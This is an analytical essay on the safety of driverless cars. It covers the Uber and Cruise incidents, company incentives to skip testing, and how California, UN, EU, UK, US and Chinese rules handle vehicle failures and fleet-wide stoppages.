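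Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, had emailed its leaders and lawyers a safety warning. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes Miller's claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 times that month. The board counted 37 crashes and incidents in a year and a half, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. Both counts may be right, since the board included only cars that were driving themselves and Miller also blamed the operators' behaviour. Miller wanted two people in each car again. He also thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still get the safety data it needed, as Smart Cities Dive reported. If so, most of the driving exposed the public to risk while adding little useful safety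 data.

### What Cruise told the authorities

A company suffers for a failure only if other people find out about it. After one of its robotaxis dragged a woman about 20 feet in a crash on 2 October 2023, Cruise did a poor job of telling people what had happened. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024.

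At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that day. The company met separately with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, and jointly with the city's transport agency, police and fire department. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video at each meeting and wait for questions.

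Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging at any of the four meetings. Connection problems probably disrupted the video at the first three. The video played properly at the fourth, a joint meeting, where officials saw the dragging and asked about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but took ten days to give it to the DMV.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Cruise's deputy general counsel, who had to approve it, had discussed the dragging earlier that day. In the second report, a week later, Cruise wrote that there were "no updates". It described the dragging in its third report, a month after the crash, when General Motors pressed it to do so.

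Cruise told journalists even less. It showed them a video that ended before its car hit the woman, and said the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. It kept doing this into the afternoon, hours after its leaders had learned that the car had not stopped immediately.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence to establish that Cruise meant to mislead them, and noted that the company had shared the full video with some agencies on the first day. But it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

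The firm did not list commercial motives among its reasons. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the whole crash and left out the hit-and-run driver. Cruise also had a commercial interest, since it was trying to expand in San Francisco and the DMV's director was due at its offices that day to discuss a larger fleet. That interest would explain a wish to keep quiet, but it does not prove one. The distinction matters because training and clear responsibilities can correct poor judgement, but training people who have a motive to hide something will only help them hide it better.

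The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It also left engineers to assess the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes. Its report is therefore not evidence that Cruise cut its testing short.

Federal authorities took a harsher view of Cruise's silence. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating by January 2024, according to Fortune (2024). That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with mere bad judgement, though it concerns Cruise's conduct after the crash, not its reasons for releasing the software.

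### How much two companies can prove

Uber and Cruise are a poor sample of the industry. Investigators and journalists examined the two companies because their cars had hit someone. Outsiders seldom get to read the internal emails of a company whose cars have hurt nobody, so other companies may have had the same bonuses and demonstrations without injuring anyone, while others may have resisted the same pressure.

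Deadline pressure could plausibly lead companies to skip tests, and Uber's conduct fits that explanation, but the Uber and Cruise cases don't show how often this happens. The Uber accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees, some of whom may have had grudges, and the Cruise report covers the weeks after a crash. A proper study would compare release decisions at several companies, including some with good records, and check whether those with tighter deadlines ran fewer tests.

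### What carelessness costs a company

Companies also have strong reasons to be careful. Cruise lost its driverless permits and later its funding. Nine senior figures left and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops. These losses hurt Cruise far more than the $2 million in federal penalties.

The threat of closure can make the test in the invented example worth its cost. Suppose the company is worth $5 billion and the $10 million test cuts its chance of being shut down from 0.5% to 0.2%. That reduction in risk saves the company $15 million on average, so it should run the test even if it never pays any damages. Blocked streets can lead to closure just as injuries can, as when Baidu lost four months of business in Wuhan.

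Some companies have also limited their operations without being ordered to. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, and it grounded the whole fleet the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and had only about 4,000 cars in October 2026. Both caution and cost may explain that pace, but a company rushing recklessly would probably have grown faster.

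The threat of being shut down after a crash deters only a company that otherwise expects to survive. If Uber's managers believed that a bad ride in April would end the project, a small extra risk of a crash in March would hardly have worsened their prospects. Companies that are behind their rivals or short of money have the least to lose, so they may be the most tempted to skip tests.

Punishment is also rare. By June 2026, California's DMV had acted against only two makers of driverless cars, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly. At one time, 58 companies held permits to test there. A manager who has watched dozens of companies go unpunished may put Cruise's punishment down to bad luck.

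### Remedies inside the company

A company could appoint a safety officer with the power to veto a release. At Uber, that officer would have had to approve switching off Volvo's braking, suppressing hard braking by Uber's own system and removing the second operator. Each decision had a reasonable explanation, but anyone who looked at all three together would have seen that they left one bored person as the only protection.

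The officer would face the same problem as everyone else, because people see delays but not the crashes they prevent. If one release in 20 has a serious flaw, an officer who holds up all 20 for testing will seem to have wasted everyone's time on 19 of them. The company should therefore agree the pass marks before the test and judge the officer on whether he or she applied them. Only the board of directors should be able to overrule a veto, and it should have to give its reasons in writing. After the crash, Uber created a safety department separate from its development teams. This falls short of a veto, but the NTSB thought that organisational changes like it might bring the most lasting benefit.

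An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules. Uber banned operators from using phones and had cameras that could catch violations, but hardly anyone watched the recordings. If one operator in 20 uses a phone on a typical shift, an auditor who watches one random shift from each of 60 operators has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The outside review that Uber commissioned after the crash that killed Herzberg rightly recommended unannounced checks on operators.

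A company that chooses its auditor and sets the questions can keep awkward subjects out of the audit, and even an honest auditor will then miss them. Quinn Emanuel's review covered meetings and emails thoroughly but not how Cruise tested its cars. An auditor of releases would need access to the test results and the right to publish its conclusions. It should also report to someone other than the managers whose launch it might delay.

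Protected reporting would help people like Miller. Another former Uber employee told Business Insider that the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. His account is one side of a dispute, but colleagues who hear such a story may well keep quiet, whether or not it is true. Since the crash, any employee of the unit has been able to report a concern and ask for testing to stop.

Protecting employees who report problems is of limited use if nobody has to act on the report. Miller spoke up, and the cars were still on the road five days later. A better rule would require a named person to answer a serious warning within, say, two days, and would halt the activity until they did. Some warnings will be wrong. But if one employee in a hundred at a unit of 1,000 people stopped testing for a day each year, the unit would lose ten days a year, a modest loss if it caught one bad decision.

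Changing how the company pays people looks like the most direct remedy, though ending bonuses for speed removes only one reason to hurry. Uber's driverless-car unit had bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and one former engineer blamed them for all its bad behaviour. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since abolished them. Employees also said that the unit's leaders feared losing their highly paid jobs if the project closed, which would give them a reason to want a successful demonstration even without a bonus.

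Deciding what to reward instead is harder. If a company pays for a low number of reported incidents, people will report fewer. Paying for faults found before release is better, though engineers may then report many trivial ones. To give managers a personal stake in what happens after launch, the company could also hold back part of their pay for several years and reduce it if a serious flaw emerges that agreed tests would have caught.

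These measures take time to work. The outside review for Uber warned that a safety culture does not appear fully formed after a "near-death experience", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). Uber expected to take four to five years to put its new safety management system fully in place. In a simulation with software from September 2018, its car detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This shows that the engineers had fixed the known faults, but not that the new organisation would find other faults in future.

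All four remedies work best when managers skip a test even though doing so is bad for the company, and they do much less when skipping it saves the company money. In the invented example, a company that bears 40% of the harm loses $4 million by running the test, even if its auditor is honest and its staff are well protected. Its safety officer could still veto the launch, but the directors would have a financial reason to overrule the veto or appoint someone more accommodating next time.

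## Binding rules before deployment: the argument and the laws

A company that can save money by skipping a test will sometimes skip it, even if it has a good safety officer. A government can remove that choice by refusing a permit until the company has done the test. People disagree about whether governments should do this and for which tests, and the laws now being developed differ a good deal.

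### The argument

The case for binding rules has five premises:

1. Driverless cars will have to use their fallbacks.
2. The harm a fallback does depends on choices the company makes when it designs the car.
3. Much of that harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.
4. A company's own judgement is not a reliable safeguard.
5. For some harms, correction after deployment comes too late.

The conclusion is that a company should have to meet binding duties on failure before it gets a permit.

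Hardly anyone disputes that the cars will use their fallbacks. At an invented rate of one fault every 20,000 miles, Waymo's California fleet would need a fallback about 18 times a day. If better engineering made faults ten times rarer while the fleet grew fivefold, the fleet would still need one about nine times a day.

The premise about design is true, but it should also cover staffing. The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped on fast roads because of how Baidu had programmed them to respond to a lost connection, and Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because its designers wanted it to pull over after minor collisions. But a broken axle will stop even a well-designed car, and the harm then depends on how soon a recovery driver arrives. Including staffing affects the choice of law, because an approval that covers only the vehicle leaves out the recovery driver.

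A patient waiting for an ambulance never agreed to the risk of a robotaxi blocking the street. The patient never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, but governments test those drivers before licensing them rather than accept their own assurance that they are competent. In Britain, the test may include an emergency stop. The patient's lack of consent supports a similar check on robotaxis.

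The evidence that companies judge badly comes mainly from Uber and Cruise, which are a poor sample. But the premise holds even if only some companies are careless, as long as outsiders cannot tell in advance which ones.

A harder objection is that regulators judge badly too. California's DMV had given Cruise its driverless permits, and the state's utilities commission let the company expand less than two months before the dragging. A second check is still useful if it can catch what the first one missed. If a company's own review misses one dangerous flaw in ten, a regulator whose own tests catch half of the missed flaws cuts that to one in twenty. A regulator that only reads the company's account of its tests will catch far fewer, because the account will omit whatever the engineers overlooked.

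Correction after deployment works better for some flaws than for others. Waymo's California fleet drives about 362,000 miles a day. The flaws in this table are hypothetical.

| Flaw | How often it causes harm | When a fleet of that size would expect the first case | Harm before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car clips the mirrors of parked cars | Every 100,000 miles | After 7 hours | About 25 mirrors, if the repair takes a week |
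| The car drives off with a person underneath | Every 50 million miles | After four and a half months | One person, possibly killed |
| The whole fleet stops when the power fails | Every large blackout | At the next blackout | Hundreds of blocked streets in one evening |

Correcting the mirror flaw after deployment is good enough because the company can update every car within days. A permit rule about mirrors would waste time. The other two flaws do grave harm the first time they appear, and ordinary driving gives little warning of either.

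### From the premises to a permit

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only if someone can write a rule that reduces the harm, and if that rule prevents more harm than the delay causes. The delay can be short, because a company can run most useful tests of a fallback while it is still building the cars.

Legal liability is a cheaper remedy that might also work. If courts made companies pay for all the harm their cars caused, the companies would run every worthwhile test without being told to. California already requires companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Liability works tolerably well for ordinary crashes, because the victim knows who hit her and the car has recorded the crash. It works badly when a robotaxi delays a patient's ambulance, because the harm to the patient is hard to prove.

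The argument for setting rules in advance is strongest where lawsuits work poorly or the harm is irreversible. Such cases include blocked emergency vehicles, whole fleets stopping together, and cars that move while someone is underneath. The argument is much weaker for how well the cars drive in general.

"Before deployment" can mean before a company's first ride or before its fleet grows. For failures that involve many cars, tying some duties to fleet growth is more sensible than imposing them all before the first ride. Ten robotaxis cannot bring a city to a standstill, so requiring a complete blackout plan before the tenth car would be excessive, but the same company does need one when it has 800 cars.

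### Three objections to written rules

Written rules can become outdated. For years, California made companies report every "disengagement", each time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV abolished these reports in April 2026. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed real failures with routine precautions. An expiry date would help, since an agency that had to renew a rule every three years would have to consider whether it still works.

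Rules can also encourage companies to treat safety as paperwork. A California applicant must certify that it has tested its cars and "is satisfied" that they are safe, and must sign its reports under penalty of perjury. The penalty deters lying, but it has no effect on managers who have convinced themselves that the car is ready.

Spot checks are a better defence. Suppose a safety case makes 50 claims, and the evidence for ten of them is inadequate. A regulator that picks five claims at random and demands the raw evidence has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of those ten. It needs only enough engineers to examine five claims properly.

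The most serious objection is that one rule won't suit every street. Requiring a failing car to leave the traffic lane is sensible on a wide avenue. On a street with a busy cycle lane along the kerb, it could send a car whose sensors have partly failed into the path of cyclists. California's rule requires companies to explain how a car will move away from active lanes "to the extent practicable". That qualifier avoids the problem, but it also gives companies an excuse for nearly any stop in a traffic lane.

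An outcome standard would work on more streets, because the company could choose the manoeuvre as long as few people came to harm. But a company has no outcomes to show before its cars are on the road, so one solution is to let the fleet grow in stages.

Suppose the regulator lets a company start with 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, and allows no more than one stop of over ten minutes in a live lane per 500,000 miles. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the company must drive 1.5 million miles without such a stop to show that it meets the limit, which takes 100 days. It may then run 400 cars, but the limit tightens to one stop per 2 million miles. The company must now drive 6 million miles without a long stop, which takes the larger fleet another 100 days. Because the limit tightens in proportion to the fleet's size, a company at the limit would cause about 11 long stops a year with either fleet.

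The scheme would sometimes hold back a good company. A fleet ten times better than the limit would still have about a one in four chance of a long stop during the 100 days, which would force it to start again. A blackout may not happen in that time, so each stage would also need a drill to test how the fleet handles one.

### What California asks for

California's April 2026 rules are among the most detailed on failure. An applicant for a deployment permit must describe how its cars react outside their operational design domain (ODD) and how they come to a controlled stop if the automated driving system (ADS) fails. It must also describe what a car does when its data link fails, and who at the company does what once a car has reached a minimal risk condition (MRC). These descriptions would have been useful in Wuhan, where the public still does not know what Baidu had planned.

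The rules are weaker on proof of how a car behaves when it fails. The California DMV requires 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one for ordinary-sized cars, according to Covington. At one fault every 20,000 miles, the cars would have only two or three faults during the driverless miles. The DMV does not require the company to cause a set number of failures and show how the car responds.

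Instead, the company submits a description of its safety case covering 14 areas, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help review it. The DMV did not prescribe a single safety standard because none covers the whole subject. It also asks the company to explain how the evidence supports the case, but doesn't require all of the evidence, which can be extremely long. This is reasonable for an agency with limited staff, but a reviewer who sees only the description will struggle to notice problems such as siren recordings that all came from open roads.

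Before granting the permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules do not define the phrase. This lets the department respond to dangers nobody has listed, but it leaves a company unsure what standard it must meet.

A deployment permit has no expiry date. The company must apply again, and usually drive another 25,000 test miles, if it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a new area, a new type of road or a new car model. Fleet size and driving software are not on the list, so a company could go from 50 cars to 5,000, or rewrite the code that determines where its cars stop, without a new application. The DMV can reduce the size of a fleet that causes trouble, but the company does not have to show in advance that it can manage a larger one.

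Once the cars are running, the company must report each immobilisation. The California State Assembly lists the details to report, including how long the stop lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, the road's speed limit, and what staff tried before somebody drove the car away. A company applying for its first deployment permit must submit a year of these reports.

The definition leaves a large gap because it counts a stop only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car. At most 64 of the 1,593 stoppages on the evening of the San Francisco blackout would have met it, since the other cars drove on by themselves. Yet the Assembly cites that blackout as an example of the problem the reports should reveal. Companies would not have to report a car that blocked a junction for half an hour until a remote employee answered its request. The state could fix this by making companies report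 any stop in a live lane that lasts longer than, say, five minutes and isn't caused by traffic.

### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement, including Japan and most of Europe. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each government in that group has to write the rules into its own law before they bind anyone.

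Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation becomes law at the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a maker to have an audited system for managing safety, to present a safety case, and to monitor its cars after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks. This addresses the objection that rules become outdated, since a maker can adopt new methods without waiting for an amendment. It also makes the rules' effectiveness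 depend a good deal on how hard the approval authority questions the safety case.

Under the regulation, a car must not unreasonably disrupt traffic. This could be the outcome standard a crowded city needs, but so far it is vague. A British proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would treat ordinary driving that makes others slow down, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, as acceptable. The proposal does not help a city judge a robotaxi that has stood in a single-lane street for twenty minutes.

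A car that fails must try to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's replacement for the minimal risk condition. The maker must report when a car needed to reach one and did not. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International commented in April 2026 that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. SAE also said that it does not require a report under this heading if the car nearly hits somebody on the way there.

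Suppose a robotaxi loses its main computer and stops across a tram line with its hazard lights on. Under SAE's definition, it has reached a stable stopped state, so the maker has no failed stop to report, even if the car blocks trams for an hour. In California, if someone had to retrieve the car, the company would have to report the stop and state that the car was on rails.

The drafting group could have closed the gap in its guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July the group instead removed the passages about the chosen stopping place and described failure as not reaching a safe state in the way the maker's own safety case sets out. Stopping on tram lines would therefore not count as a failure if the maker's safety case allowed it. The group agreed to look later at stops whose location contributes to a collision, but a blocked ambulance involves no collision, so that work may miss the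 most common complaint from cities.

The group has also postponed its work on remote assistance. A British paper from October suggests possible new requirements for what a car must do when expected remote help does not come, as happened to hundreds of cars in San Francisco. The next round of talks begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and draft amendments are due by January 2029. If Waymo keeps to its plan, it will have had 20,000 cars on the road for a year by then.

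Some of this delay is justified. Dozens of governments had to agree, and a common text that omits remote assistance is better than no text. Meanwhile, a country that applies the regulation can write its own rules for the companies that run the cars, because an approval covers only the vehicle.

### Europe, Britain, the United States and China

The European Union adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, in 2022 and amended them in 2026. The 2022 version requires a failing car to stop in the safest place possible, given the traffic and the road, and normally to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Makers must report cases in which a car could not reach its minimal risk condition. "Safest possible" is stricter than "stable", but a maker can still argue that the middle of the lane was the safest place its damaged car could reach.

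Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates companies as well as their cars. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, judged against published safety principles. These principles must aim to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, so the Act also covers recovery drivers, who would fall outside a vehicle approval.

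The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold it. A similar law in San Francisco would have given Cruise's staff a strong reason to mention the dragging without being asked. The Act's requirements for how a car stops depend on the detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government did not plan to have the full scheme running until the second half of 2027.

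American federal law still doesn't require approval before driverless cars are released, so in practice the states decide whether to require it. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to publish safety assessments of their own cars. Covington describes these assessments as mostly high-level accounts that the agency neither approves nor comments on. In July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments for new guidance that may cover emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car does after a crash. The topics are good ones, but the guidance will be voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

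| | California | UN Regulation 185 | EU, as adopted in 2022 | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the maker describe the stop? | Yes, including the stop after the ADS fails | Yes, in the safety case | Yes | No |
| Must it prove that the stop works? | Partly, through test miles and a described safety case | Partly, through tests and an audited safety case | Partly, through tests and an audit | No |
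| Must it report bad stops? | Yes, if somebody has to fetch or drive the car | If the car fails to reach the condition, wherever it stops | If the car fails to reach the condition | Only if there is a crash |
| Must it plan for a fleet failure? | It must describe its response to a lost network, but may add cars without a new application | Remote assistance is left for later | Mostly a matter for national law | No |

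The last row is the weakest everywhere, even though the two largest failures so far, in San Francisco and Wuhan, both involved many cars at once.

China responded to the Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026 by freezing new robotaxi permits nationwide a few weeks later. It began issuing them again in July. The freeze was fast and simple, and it stopped fleets from growing while officials looked for the cause. But it also held up companies whose cars had not failed, and it did nothing about the thousands of robotaxis already on the road. Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the permits issued since July are based on better evidence than the earlier ones.

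A mandatory national standard may do more good. China's delegate told the UN group in January that the country was basing its rule on the UN draft and adding more detailed provisions. China's June 2026 draft would require a car to cope on its own when communication or remote help fails, a subject the UN group has put off.

### Who decides for a dense city

National or state governments make all these rules, but the cars block city streets. A city in California can send the cars away from an emergency, but it cannot refuse the service or limit its size.

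There is a sound argument for leaving the main decision to the state. Los Angeles County contains 88 cities, and a robotaxi crossing it could pass through a dozen of them in an hour. If each city had its own rules on braking or sensors, no company could comply with all of them. Few cities have staff who could assess a safety case. Cities also have motives other than safety, such as protecting taxi drivers.

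The argument for the cities is that they know local details the state does not. A fire chief knows which street the engines use when the main road floods, and a transport department knows where one stopped car will hold up six trams. A safety case written for a whole state will not include these details.

In August 2025, New York City's transport department allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a person at the wheel. Testing without one would have required a change in state law. Early in 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis carry paying passengers in New York State, but only outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature. Excluding the whole city would have avoided having to work out which streets were unsuitable. It would have kept robotaxis off the streets where a stop does the most harm,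 but also away from the largest number of potential passengers.

In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human operator in every robotaxi and a study of the cars' effects before any service began. The study is a sensible precaution if the city sets a deadline and asks the fire department the right questions. A permanent operator requirement is harder to justify, because it would ban cars without one no matter how well a company could handle their failures.

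A better division would give each government the questions it can answer. The state would decide whether the car and the company are fit to operate at all. The city would decide where and when a stopped car is intolerable, such as outside a fire station, on tram tracks, or around a stadium on match days. The company would have to keep its cars away from those places or show that it could remove a stopped car within minutes.

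A hostile city could misuse even this power by declaring every street intolerable. The city should have to give a reason for each restriction, such as the number of fire engines that use the street, and the company should be able to appeal to the state. If the state had to decide within 60 days, neither side could win by stalling.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

California has used its new power to restrict a permit without suspending it. The case involves freeways rather than narrow streets, but it tests how well a regulator can correct a large company after something goes wrong.

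Waymo's cars drove past closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped using freeways in May and recalled about 4,000 robotaxis after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

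In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another seemed to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway trips were an "imminent hazard" to the public and barred them starting 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures that the state and Waymo had put in place after similar events on 18 May.

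According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo cannot test a repair on a Californian freeway without someone at the wheel. Its cars may still use ordinary streets. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then halted freeway rides in its other markets. That affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

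This worked well as a sanction. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the whole permit, or ask the company to accept limits voluntarily, as it did when it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023. An agency with only a drastic penalty will hesitate to use it, especially against a service that gives more than a million rides a month. This time the DMV acted within days and stopped only the dangerous part of the service. A company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

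It was less successful at protecting the people working on the road, who faced driverless cars in the spring and again in the autumn, after a recall that was supposed to solve the problem. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but that was partly luck, and a regulator that acts only after an incident is relying on the first few being mild.

Construction zones are a common hazard, and California's application form lists them among the conditions that a company must consider. But the form requires only a description, and a company can describe a closed ramp accurately without showing that its cars stay out of one. A demonstration on closed ramps, with some of the signs missing or knocked over, might have exposed the weakness before the first passenger used a freeway, though it would not necessarily have prevented all the failures.

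A test before release might also have missed the fault. Waymo presumably tested its repair before returning in July, but its cars still drove into a closure in November. Tests before release and sanctions afterwards catch different mistakes, so a state that gives up either will miss some.

The ban is also weak evidence of how the DMV would respond to blocked streets. A car heading for a road crew is obviously dangerous, and the highway patrol saw some of this happen. A robotaxi stuck in a narrow street looks harmless until a fire engine needs to get past, so officials may find it harder to call a long record of such stops an imminent hazard. They could use their ordinary power to restrict a permit, which does not require an imminent hazard, but they would first need complete reports of the stops.

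The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The rules require only that the company submit data and don't specify how much. Since one repair has already failed, the DMV could reasonably ask Waymo to test the cars on many kinds of staged closures, chosen by someone outside the company. If the cars stayed out of 300 in a row, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1% of similar closures.
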